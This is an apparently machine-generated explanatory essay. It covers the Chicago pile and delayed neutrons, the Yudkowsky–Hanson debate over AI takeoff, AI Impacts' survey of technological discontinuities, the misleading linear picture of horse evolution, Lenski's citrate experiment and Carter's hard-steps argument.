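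The Chicago physicists knew before they built the pile that some neutrons come out late. Three of them described an experiment on this in a May 1942 report, which Smyth quotes. They bombarded uranium oxide with neutrons, switched off the source and counted the neutrons that still came out, which they could detect for about 13 minutes. About 1 percent of all the neutrons came at least a hundredth of a second late, and 0.07 percent came as much as a minute late. Fermi could therefore expect the pile to respond slowly. When one of the control strips was a centimeter beyond its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours.

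Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while *k* exceeds 1 by less than their share of all neutrons. This creates a second threshold at about 1.0065, above which the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. In an example from a training text by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, a research reactor with a *k* of 1.012 and no delayed neutrons increases its output more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second.

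Yudkowsky wrote that if Fermi had expected 57 layers to behave much like 56, "it wouldn't have been a good year to be a student" in Chicago. This exaggerates the danger of the 57th layer. Starting from half a watt and doubling every minute, the pile would have taken about nine minutes to reach 200 watts, the highest level the team later thought safe for people nearby. Any one of the cadmium strips could have stopped it. But the most cautious estimates were that the pile would need about 76 layers. If the team had kept building without cadmium or measurements, about ten more layers like the 57th would have raised *k* past the second threshold, where the reaction would have grown too fast for anyone to respond.

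### From Rutherford's "moonshine" to nuclear power

The chain reaction grew within minutes, but it depended on years of discoveries. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* points out that less than ten years later the pile did what he had thought impossible.

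Rutherford had good reasons to doubt that atoms could be a source of power. Physicists broke up nuclei by firing particles at them, and most of the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. The reaction also stopped unless physicists kept firing particles. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of Rutherford's speech and soon realized that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those neutrons could keep the reaction going. He applied for a patent in 1934, but he did not know which element would work, or whether any would.

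Rutherford's forecast assumed that future methods would resemble those he knew, none of which involved feedback. Szilard realized that a chain reaction would make the forecast wrong. This was a great insight, but it was not yet evidence that nuclear power was coming. A careful person in 1933 could have accepted Szilard's reasoning and still doubted that any element could sustain such a reaction.

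Fermi split uranium in Rome in 1934 without realizing it. He thought he had made new, heavier elements, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1938 for this work. Late that year, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy, in the sample. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split. The news reached American physicists in January 1939, and four American laboratories soon confirmed it. By April, two teams at Columbia University had published evidence that splitting uranium released extra neutrons, as Szilard's idea required.

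The pile came almost four years after the discovery of fission, and the first atomic bomb came less than three years after the pile. The bomb caused a sharp jump in the record of explosive power. Much of this cascade's speed came from wartime spending. The Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, cost about 2 billion dollars, and the army was already negotiating for a 350-million-dollar plutonium works before anyone knew the pile would run.

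Materials were probably the greatest difficulty, because near a threshold a small difference in purity can decide whether a project succeeds. The team built 30 trial piles and machined 40,000 graphite bricks. In one pair of trials, Fermi's colleagues changed only the brand of graphite, and *k* for a pile of unlimited size rose from 1.032 to 1.039. That gain was more than ten times the amount by which the finished pile's *k* exceeded 1. German physicists tested graphite that contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons, and wrongly concluded that graphite would not work, so their program turned to heavy water, which was scarce and expensive.

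Nuclear power spread much more slowly. The first power stations opened in the mid-1950s, and in 1973, more than thirty years after the pile, nuclear plants produced only about 3 percent of the world's electricity. The share reached about 17 percent around 1990. A station needs years of construction, large loans and public consent, and a fast nuclear reaction doesn't speed up any of them.

### The dispute over the analogy

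Yudkowsky told the story of the pile to show that a regular cycle can still produce an abrupt change. He called its relevance to self-improving AI "inexact", since a program that improves itself must find a new improvement each time. But he thought that if improvements regularly led to further improvements, one could still ask what their average multiplication factor was.

In the comments on the same post, one reader objected that the story suited Hanson better. Fermi had trusted an established theory that made a precise prediction, and Hanson was using established economics to argue that an explosive takeoff was unlikely. In this reader's view, Yudkowsky was more like someone warning Fermi that his theory might be wrong, without saying where. Another reader replied that Hanson had nothing like Fermi's theory either, only a rough line through several historical events, but added that Yudkowsky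 had no mathematical or detailed physical model to quantify his own prediction. Hanson agreed that models of economic growth were far less precise than the physics of fission, though he thought them at least as well tested as Yudkowsky's ideas.

The second reader's objection is stronger. The pile proves that a small change can turn a process that dies out into one that keeps growing, but it is no evidence that any other process is close to such a point. Predicting when growth will take off, and how fast, requires knowing the gain per round and the length of a round. Fermi could measure these because neutrons are all alike and he could experiment safely below the threshold. Nobody in 2008 had comparable measurements for AI research.

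The lack of a model is a reason to distrust confident predictions on either side, since a threshold can exist even if no one has calculated where it is. In Chicago, someone with a neutron counter but no theory would still have had some warning, because the reading almost tripled between the 51st layer and the 54th.

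## A survey of sudden jumps in technology

The nuclear chain reaction became a standard example of sudden change because it is so striking, so we cannot use it to estimate how often technology advances in jumps. To find out, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collected records of many other technologies. It began publishing the results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) and had finished most of the work by 2020.

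### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. It divides each new rise by the average rate up to then and subtracts the time since the last record. Anything over ten years counts as a jump, and anything over a hundred counts as a large one.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) provides a simple example. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. The first one that physicists found, in 1911, was mercury, which works below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record was 35 kelvin, so it had risen by 30.8 degrees in 75 years, or 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a ceramic containing yttrium, barium and copper raised it to 93 kelvin. The size of the jump is:

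(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 = about 140 years

Another material reached 105 kelvin the same year. At the old rate, those 12 degrees would have taken 29 years, but AI Impacts counted them as only ten years of progress because the jump to 93 kelvin had already raised the average rate since 1911 to about 1.2 degrees a year.

Subtracting the elapsed time also affects what counts as a jump. If a technology doesn't improve for a century and then advances all at once to where the old trend would have put it, AI Impacts records no jump.

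Many records are too short or irregular to show a clear trend, and a new point far from the best guess is not very surprising in such a record. One of the researchers therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. AI Impacts calls the jumps that passed this test "robust".

### What the search found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 case studies and found at least one jump in 20 of them. It counted 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress, including 39 worth at least a century. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, since one event can cause jumps on several measures.

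Only 20 of the 88 jumps counted as robust. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, did not, although it was 1,465 years ahead of the earlier trend in speed across the Atlantic. It was faster than his first mainly because he now knew where he was going.

Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | About 2650 BCE | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
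| Steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
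| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium-barium-copper superconductor | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

### Thresholds on another measure

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses each of the ten events. Some of the jumps happened because a technology had to pass a threshold on one measure before its progress on another could count.

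Early planes are the clearest case. Their speed made no difference to the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But the first planes could fly only a few hundred feet. By the time a converted bomber made the crossing in 1919, planes had been getting faster for 16 years. The bomber took about 16 hours, at four times the speed of the best liner, so those years of gradual improvement showed up in the record all at once.

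For missiles, the jump was unavoidable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed *v* travels a distance of *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is *v*/√2. To cover a distance *d*, it therefore needs a ground speed of:

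√(*gd*/2)

A missile needs a speed of about 6,900 knots to travel 1,600 miles. The record for a plane in 1945 was 288 knots. A missile slow enough to fit the earlier trend would have fallen into the sea soon after launch. The first missile with enough range, the Soviet R-7, flew at about 10,000 knots in 1957.

Grace points out that someone tracking the speeds of both rockets and planes could have forecast this jump. Rockets were improving faster, and simple physics gave the speed they needed to cross an ocean.

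### New physical effects

Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power, or two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, another 11 doublings. At the earlier pace, those would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact figures and gives about 7,000 years. These estimates depend heavily on treating earlier progress as exponential. If we treat it as linear, the rounded figures used here give three million years.

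AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump to nuclear weapons to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, rather than to the chain reaction. But the chain reaction helps explain why no weak nuclear bomb came first, since a bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium to work. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that timing also contributed. Nuclear bombs were already worth building by the time anyone discovered they were possible, so spending rose from almost nothing to an enormous sum within a few years.

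The new superconductors also surprised physicists. The accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductors that worked above about 30 kelvin. After researchers found that some ceramics worked above this limit, they tried similar materials, and the record temperature began to rise by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41.

Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace like this one. Grace counted 15 trends in which progress changed speed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. Part of the pattern may come from the method, because the first records set after progress speeds up are likely to look like jumps compared with the old pace.

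### Unusual ambition

Other jumps happened because someone decided to build something few people needed. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the ship *Great Eastern* to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few people wanted to go. It never filled its holds and lost money for years before its owners sold it. The buyers used it to lay telegraph cables, including the second one across the Atlantic.

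Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten the people of Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 42 kilometers, a jump in the height record. But they were small and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city, and the barrel soon wore out. Grace thinks engineers could perhaps have built such a gun much earlier but had no good reason to. If so, the jump came from a change in what an army wanted rather than a sudden advance in technology.

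The *Great Eastern* was more innovative, with an iron double hull, so her size reflected engineering as well as ambition. How far ahead of her time she was depends on the earlier trend we compare her with. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses the Royal Navy's largest warships, because AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general. *Discontinuous Progress*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, instead compares her length with that of other ships. The third row below is a rough calculation from AI Impacts' data.

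| Measure | Earlier trend | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnage (cargo capacity) | Exponential, long-term | 416 |
| Weight | Exponential, long-term | 407 |
| Tonnage | Exponential, from the records of 1839 and 1852 only | About 117 |
| Length | Sempere's estimate | About 40 |
| Weight | Hyperbolic | 13 |
| Tonnage | Hyperbolic | 11 |

The jump is smaller in length than in tonnage, partly because doubling a ship's length without changing its shape multiplies its volume by eight. The *Great Eastern* had about six times the tonnage of the largest warship of 1852, but it was less than twice as long as earlier ships.

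The jump almost disappears if we fit a hyperbola to the earlier trend. Warship tonnage had been growing faster and faster, and 1 divided by its cube fell in roughly a straight line. This quantity fell by 44 percent between HMS *Queen* in 1839, at 3,104 tons, and HMS *Duke of Wellington* in 1852, at 3,759 tons. If it kept falling by the same amount each year, it would reach zero about 17 years later, in 1869, when the tonnage would be infinite. A ship launched in 1858 could therefore be at most 11 years ahead of the trend, however large she was.

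A hyperbolic trend is a poor reason to call the *Great Eastern* unsurprising, because close to the date when a hyperbola becomes infinite, no ship of any size could count as a large jump. The curve also failed soon afterwards, since nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. But the exponential estimate of 416 years also has a weakness, because it assumes growth of only about 0.4 percent a year, and warships had recently been growing by about 1.5 percent. The ship was well ahead of her time on any of these trends, but "400 years" gives a false impression of precision.

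### Jumps that changed little, and changes without jumps

A large jump need not have large consequences. The tallest structures took about seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 meters. Then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 meters, and within about a century the Egyptians had built a pyramid 146.5 meters tall. Nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

The first transatlantic telegraph worked for only about a month. For short messages, its speed was more than two thousand years ahead of the earlier trend, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts also tracked the total capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018 and found no jumps.

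Some famous technologies caused no clear jump. The rapid fall in American syphilis deaths began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. The drug that penicillin replaced was probably about as effective in people who took it, but treatment with it was much more unpleasant. In Western Europe, the number of books produced doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards, so the clearest effect was faster growth. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which removed seeds from cotton, was 10 to 25 years ahead of earlier machines, but the data are poor. American cotton production was growing just as fast before he built it.

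### How common are jumps?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large and robust jump. On average, such jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress. Grace wrote that the jumps were more common than she had expected, "though still not that common".

These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. It collected about ninety suggestions and at one point offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. The trends also overlap, as four of the ten events came from three measures of speed across the Atlantic.

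Gaps in the data can create false jumps. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear more than a thousand years ahead of their time, perhaps only because the researchers found no records of the machines in between. The survey also contains mistakes. Grace gives the height record before the Paris Gun as about a mile, but AI Impacts' own table has a balloon reaching more than four miles in 1803. She expected many small errors to remain, but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

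Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find where progress is fast. Until the 1940s, the brightest artificial light grew brighter by about half a percent a year, so a lamp needed to be only 65 percent brighter than the last to be a century ahead. Over the next 65 years, the rate averaged 90 percent a year, so a lamp would have to be several billion billion billion times brighter to be a century ahead. This may be one reason seven of the nine robust jumps AI Impacts found since 1900, including smaller ones, had happened by 1960.

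Sempere took 50 technologies from a list of histories on Wikipedia, so that he would not be choosing them for their jumps. The list included aviation, condoms, furniture and roller coasters. He read about each technology and judged whether it had ever advanced suddenly. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", which gives a base rate of 24 percent. He then guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be four of the 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded up to about 10 percent.

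The guess of a third seems reasonable. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies in which Sempere saw a big jump, and found a large and robust jump in three of them. But seven is a small sample, and Sempere relied on his own judgment. For example, he counted the printing press as a big jump, whereas AI Impacts did not think the data showed a clear one.

A technology is also much more likely to have a big jump at some point in its history than in any particular year. Excluding printing, Sempere found that the first big jump came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. This implies a chance of about 1 percent a year for technologies that have such a jump. Since 10 percent do, the chance for a technology chosen at random is about 0.1 percent a year.

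### Which measures matter?

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the value of this kind of evidence in written conversations with Ajeya Cotra and other researchers. Christiano expected AI to improve gradually on the measures people cared about, as most technologies had. Cotra explained that his view allowed for sudden firsts. The Wright brothers' plane, for example, flew when earlier machines had not, but it had little immediate effect on the cost of travel, which many people were working to reduce.

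Competition may make sudden jumps rarer in the measures people care about. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hard for ways to improve such measures and find many small ones. AI Impacts' results fit this. In 16 trends for single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, there were 73 jumps, or 4.6 per trend. In six trends closer to a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, there were only two jumps, neither of them large. However, six trends is a small sample, and the researchers had to judge which measures captured a product's purpose.

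The Atlantic crossing is a mixed case. Between 1841 and 1909, shipping lines competed for the title of fastest liner, and the speed record rose in small steps. Later, when fewer people seem to have been trying to break it, it rose in larger steps, which AI Impacts treats as weak support for the same idea. But the largest jump since Columbus came in 1919, when a bomber flew across and broke the same record the shipping lines had competed for. The bomber carried only its two-man crew, so it was no use to ordinary passengers, but the jump would still have surprised anyone following the record.

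Yudkowsky objected that once people know what happened, they can usually find a measure that shows smooth progress. As Scott Alexander summarizes the point in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, progress may look gradual to people who know which measure to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. People can also make the opposite error. One comment on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* accuses people of choosing both the measure and the time window to suit their story.

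Whether nuclear weapons were a sudden jump depends on the measure. Explosive power per kilogram rose more than two-thousandfold in 1945, but explosive power per dollar may not have risen. AI Impacts estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 for every ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, or about $111,000 including the cost of developing the bombs and building the factories. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison favors TNT, because its price leaves out the rest of the bomb, but it gives no sign of a sudden saving. Military budgets alone might not have shown a revolution in explosives, even though a single plane could now destroy a city.

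Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that records of ships and buildings would have been almost useless for predicting the power of a nuclear bomb, which depended on the physics of the nucleus. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, agreed that knowing about new physics should change the forecast, but thought that forecasters without such knowledge should still start from how rarely other technologies had jumped.

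## Horse evolution and the belief that evolution has a direction

Both sudden and gradual change can seem to have a direction, and horses are the best-known example in evolution. In many natural history museums, a row of skeletons begins with *Hyracotherium*, an animal about the size of a fox terrier that lived some 55 million years ago. It had four toes on each front foot and three on each back foot. The animals after it are larger, with fewer toes and taller teeth. The row ends with *Equus*, the genus of living horses, zebras and donkeys, which have one hoof on each foot.

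The skeletons are real and in the right order, and modern horses probably descend from something like *Hyracotherium*. But the row is misleading because it leaves out nearly all the other horses that ever lived.

### From ladder to bush

In 1870 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known supporter, used three European fossils to show horses losing toes and growing longer teeth. Four years later the American paleontologist Othniel Marsh showed the same trend in American fossils. According to the Hooper Museum, the two men agreed in 1876 that horses had evolved mainly in North America and had repeatedly spread to Europe from there. Huxley's three fossils came from separate migrations, and each group had died out. His series had looked convincing even though none of the animals descended from another.

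Marsh drew a chart of the American horse fossils for Huxley's lecture in New York, and museums copied the idea. *Fossil Horses, Orthogenesis, and Communicating Evolution in Museums* describes a classic version from 1926, which suggests progress by placing the oldest fossils at the bottom and *Equus* at the top.

Specialists already knew that the horse family tree had branches. A diagram from 1907 shows several groups of horses living at the same time, and in 1951 George Gaylord Simpson published a tree with many branches. Simpson still thought that the early part of the record was close to a straight line, and that one genus, *Mesohippus*, had gradually turned into the next, *Miohippus*. In 1989 Donald Prothero and Neil Shubin used foot bones to show that *Miohippus* had branched off from *Mesohippus*, which then lived alongside it for at least four million years.

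Bruce MacFadden's 1988 tree has even more branches. At least 19 new species appeared in North America between 18 and 15 million years ago, and about 16 species lived there at any one time for the next seven million years. Then most of them died out. *Equus* later disappeared from the Americas and survived only in the Old World.

Many museums continued to show horse evolution as a straight line. In a 2012 survey of 20 American displays, 11 showed it entirely or mainly as a line, five entirely or mainly as a tree, and four as a mixture. The American Museum of Natural History's *Evolution of Horses* describes a display that now shows both the line and the tree. The display includes *Calippus*, which was smaller than some earlier horses, and *Neohipparion*, a late horse that still had three toes.

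### Why a ladder needs a single survivor

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that horses became the standard example of evolutionary progress because so few kinds of horse survived. Only one genus is left, so a drawing of horse evolution as a ladder has an obvious end point. Rodents, bats and antelopes have been much more successful, but nobody draws their evolution this way, because they have too many living species for any one to be the natural end point.

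Tracing the ancestors of any surviving species makes its evolution look like a ladder. A species can give rise to many others but usually has only one parent species, so the path back through its ancestors never branches and leaves out all the other lines.

This can make a trend appear where there was none. Suppose a species splits into two, one 10 percent larger than its parent and the other 10 percent smaller, and each new species later splits in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 species, and their average size is the same as at the start. But 56 of them have at least eight increases among their ten steps. If one of those 56 is the only survivor, a museum display of its ancestors will show a lineage growing larger, with at most two decreases.

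That would happen only about one time in 18. But a museum can also choose which feature to show. If ten unrelated features change in this way, there is a 69 percent chance that at least one of them will take at least eight steps in the same direction, up or down, along the survivor's line.

Gould's example was *Nannippus*, a slender dwarf horse with three toes on each foot. It lived in North and Central America for about eight million years and died out about two million years ago. If *Nannippus* had survived and *Equus* had not, the last horse in the row would be not much bigger than the first and would still have side toes. *Nannippus* had very tall teeth, so a museum could still show a trend in teeth, but Gould doubted that it would have become famous.

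However, choosing the survivor does not fully explain the growth in size. MacFadden found 24 pairs of species in which he could confidently identify one as the ancestor of the other, and the later species was smaller in only five. If shrinking had been as likely as not, the chance of finding five or fewer would have been about 1 in 300. Horses therefore did tend to get larger, at least in these pairs, but there were many exceptions.

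### How evolutionary trees become stories

Simplifying any large tree requires similar choices. *Telling the Tree* (O'Hara, 1992) compares biologists with historians, who cannot mention everything and so choose events from a particular point of view. Protestant and Catholic historians of Britain can correct each other, but historians of evolution are all human, so nobody notices the point of view they share.

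O'Hara identified four habits that turn an evolutionary tree into a story about humans. Writers arrange living animals in a sequence, as if lemurs were an earlier stage of apes. They cut off side branches to leave a "main line". They name groups that exclude some of their descendants, as "reptiles" usually excludes birds, and treat these groups as stages. They show the branches near humans in more detail than the rest.

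The last habit is hard to spot because the simplified tree may contain no errors. O'Hara calculated that a balanced tree with 16 end points can be simplified in 676 ways. One way merges neighboring branches evenly. Another keeps each close relative of humans separate and merges everything else, so that a bushy tree looks like a staircase leading to us. Both simplified trees are correct, but readers will draw very different conclusions from them.

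A textbook quoted by O'Hara called the move onto land "the greatest adventure of all" for vertebrates. But nearly half of vertebrate species are teleosts, the main group of bony fish, and most of these have never left the water. O'Hara wrote a short account from an arthropod's perspective to show how arbitrary the textbook's point of view is. In it, all other animals are "anarthropods", a sluggish group held back by their enormous size.

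He suggested drawing more neutral diagrams and writing histories from several points of view, but he did not think biologists could avoid stories altogether. Currie and Sterelny, in *In defence of story-telling*, argue that stories can be useful, because proposing a speculative link between two well-established events can show researchers what further evidence to look for. For example, the story of horses moving from forests to grassland predicts that taller teeth should appear as grasses spread. Stories do the most harm when writers judge which events were important by how the story ends.

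### Trends, constraints and goals

A trend is a net change in one direction. A constraint makes some changes impossible or unlikely. For example, the slits in chiton shells seem to have limited which kind of eye could evolve. A goal is an end that someone has in mind and works towards. Teleology is explaining a development by the end it reached, as if that end had been its goal. A trend in a row of fossils cannot show that anything was aiming at the last animal.

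The spread of grassland can explain why horses evolved hooves and taller teeth. Hooves work well on hard ground, and tall teeth take longer to wear down on tough grass. At each stage, selection favored whatever helped horses at the time, including smaller bodies where smaller horses did better.

A constraint can also produce a trend without any selection for it. Gould applied this idea to the complexity of life as a whole. Life began close to the simplest form that could survive, so it had little room to become simpler and a lot of room to become more complex. Suppose a thousand lineages start at the minimum, and each moves up or down one step at random in every round, except that none can fall below the minimum. After 100 rounds, the average is seven or eight steps up and the most complex lineage is probably more than 30 steps up. But the most common level is still the minimum, much as most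 living things are still bacteria.

Gould went further in *The Pattern of Life's History* (2001), saying that there is no progress in evolution and that much of it leads to simpler bodies. The random model shows only that a rise in the greatest complexity is weak evidence of a general push towards complexity, which does not prove his claim. *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* also accuses him of misrepresenting other biologists as naive believers in progress. The history of horse diagrams partly supports this complaint, since specialists gave up the straight line decades before Gould criticized it. His criticism applies better to museums and textbooks than to specialists.

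### Would evolution repeat itself?

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Gould imagined returning to the distant past and letting evolution run again. He expected a different living world each time, because outcomes depend on many small accidents (Blount, 2017, *Replaying evolution*). An outcome is contingent in this sense if small differences earlier could have changed it. Gould thought luck had decided which of the many early kinds of animal survived the Cambrian Period. If the first relatives of vertebrates had died out, there would have been no fish, horses or people.

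The paleontologist Simon Conway Morris disagreed in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010). His main evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. Even two very different groups of microbes, bacteria and archaea, separately evolved rotating tails for swimming, and both include species that live in extreme heat or salt. He argued that if the same solutions keep appearing, we can partly predict what life elsewhere in the universe would be like.

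*Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reviews more of this evidence. At least 49 animal lineages evolved organs that detect light. Dolphins, many fish and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs evolved similar streamlined bodies. Australia's marsupials include counterparts of 13 kinds of mammal found elsewhere, such as wolves, anteaters and flying squirrels. In one laboratory experiment, 115 populations of bacteria adapted to 42.2°C over 2,000 generations. They acquired more than 1,000 different mutations, but most seemed to affect just two systems in the cell.

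Lists of convergence cannot show how predictable evolution is, because they leave out the groups that did not converge. If 20 of 100 groups that took up life in rivers became eel-shaped, a list would include only those 20. Orgogozo also criticizes biologists for often picking a case of convergence first and looking for its cause afterwards. Many animals that live on snow are white, apparently for camouflage, but the snow flea is dark.

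Similar genes also make similar results more likely. In a catalog of 1,008 evolutionary changes that researchers had traced to particular genes, 111 genes accounted for 611. The true share is probably lower, because researchers tend to check the genes they already know about. But to the extent that the pattern is real, it reflects a constraint that related species inherited and that life with a different origin might not share.

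Gould and Conway Morris were partly answering different questions. Gould asked whether the same species and groups would appear again, while Conway Morris asked whether the same kinds of features would. A replay of evolution could easily produce fast, streamlined swimmers without producing dolphins. The two men disagree more directly about human-like intelligence, which has no comparable list of separate origins.

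### Lenski's bacteria

Biologists can replay evolution on a small scale with bacteria. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations from the identical descendants of a single *E. coli* cell. *A New Step In Evolution* (Zimmer, 2008) reports that the populations passed through more than 44,000 generations within twenty years. The bacteria live in flasks with a small amount of glucose, their usual food, and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present.

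After about 31,500 generations, some bacteria in one flask had begun to grow on citrate, though poorly at first. By 33,000 generations their descendants used it much better, and the population had grown several times larger. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 30 years none of the other 11 populations had evolved the ability.

The new ability might have come from one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on earlier changes in that particular population. Lenski's team had regularly frozen samples, so his student Zachary Blount could test this by restarting evolution from different points. If only a rare mutation was needed, early and late samples should have been equally likely to produce citrate users. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*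 reports that in three sets of replays, citrate users evolved much more often from the later samples.

Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski published the results in 2008. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among another 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. They concluded that by generation 20,000 the population had acquired at least one mutation that made citrate use more likely to evolve.

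Later research suggests how history mattered. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* explains that some bacteria in this flask had adapted to feed on acetate, a waste product of others. A weak ability to take in citrate was harmful on balance before that change but slightly helpful afterwards. By then highly beneficial mutations had also become rare, so bacteria with a small advantage were less likely to lose out to faster-growing rivals.

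In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich of the University of Idaho showed that *E. coli* can evolve the ability to use citrate much faster than it did in Lenski's experiment. They grew the bacteria under conditions that directly favored citrate use and obtained 46 separate citrate-using strains within 12 to 100 generations. The mutations were of the same general type as those in Lenski's flask. The researchers concluded that the long wait resulted from Lenski's conditions and was not a sign of a unique event. Minnich and Hovde returned to the dispute in 2025 in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, arguing that the continued failure of the bacteria in the other flasks to evolve the ability gives a misleading impression.

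The Idaho experiment shows that citrate use is not inherently hard to evolve. But it does not explain why Blount's later samples evolved it more often than his early ones under the same conditions. The acetate finding can account for both results. In Lenski's flasks, bacteria benefited from using citrate only after earlier changes, while in Idaho they benefited much sooner. The environment can therefore affect how much a trait's evolution depends on history, and the appearance of citrate use in one of Lenski's twelve flasks is weak evidence of how often it would evolve elsewhere.

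Some of the argument is about what "contingency" means. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* points out that it can mean an unlikely event, or one that depends on an earlier event and may be quite likely after it. The study found many cases of the second kind in bacteria that also evolved in strikingly similar ways, so a replay of evolution can be repeatable and still depend on history.

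### Looking back as an observer

Museum displays of horse evolution start from the horse that survived and trace its ancestry backward. People who study the history of life face a more extreme version of this problem. Anyone who asks how intelligent observers arose must live on a planet where they did, however unlikely that was. We therefore cannot infer from Earth's history alone how often life produces intelligent observers.

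In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the timing of human evolution might still provide a clue. Suppose there are a million planets, each habitable for 6 billion years. Observers appear after two steps that must happen in order, and each step has the same small chance of happening in any year.

| Average wait for each step | Planets where both happen in time | Average date of first step on those planets | Average date of second step |
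|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | All 1,000,000 | 0.1 billion years | 0.2 billion years |
| 60 billion years | About 4,700 | 2 billion years | 4 billion years |
| 120 billion years | About 1,200 | 2 billion years | 4 billion years |
| 600 billion years | About 50 | 2 billion years | 4 billion years |

If the steps are easy, observers should usually find themselves on a young planet. If the steps are hard, very few planets have observers, but on those few the steps are spread across the habitable period. Making the steps ten times harder barely changes when they occur on those planets, because any planet where they took too long has nobody to record them. An observer who sees steps at 2 and 4 billion years therefore cannot tell whether 50 planets produced observers or 4,700.

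Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the general formula. If *n* hard steps all happen within a habitable period *H*, the average date of step number *m* is:

*mH* / (*n* + 1)

Carter expected Earth to remain habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, about 10 billion years. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion, close to halfway, which fits one hard step. He allowed for two at most. Later research suggested that complex life may have only another one or two billion years. On that estimate, humans arrived about 80 percent of the way through, which fits four steps. Hanson used similar reasoning for the "Great Filter", at least one very unlikely step between lifeless matter and the colonization of space. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) traces the Great Filter idea back to Carter.

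The same reasoning applies to the origin of life. Life on Earth appeared within a few hundred million years of the end of the heavy meteorite bombardment. If the steps from first life to observers usually take billions of years, only planets where life started early have time to produce observers. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) therefore warns against treating Earth's early date as a measure of how easily or how often life begins.

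### The 2025 reassessment

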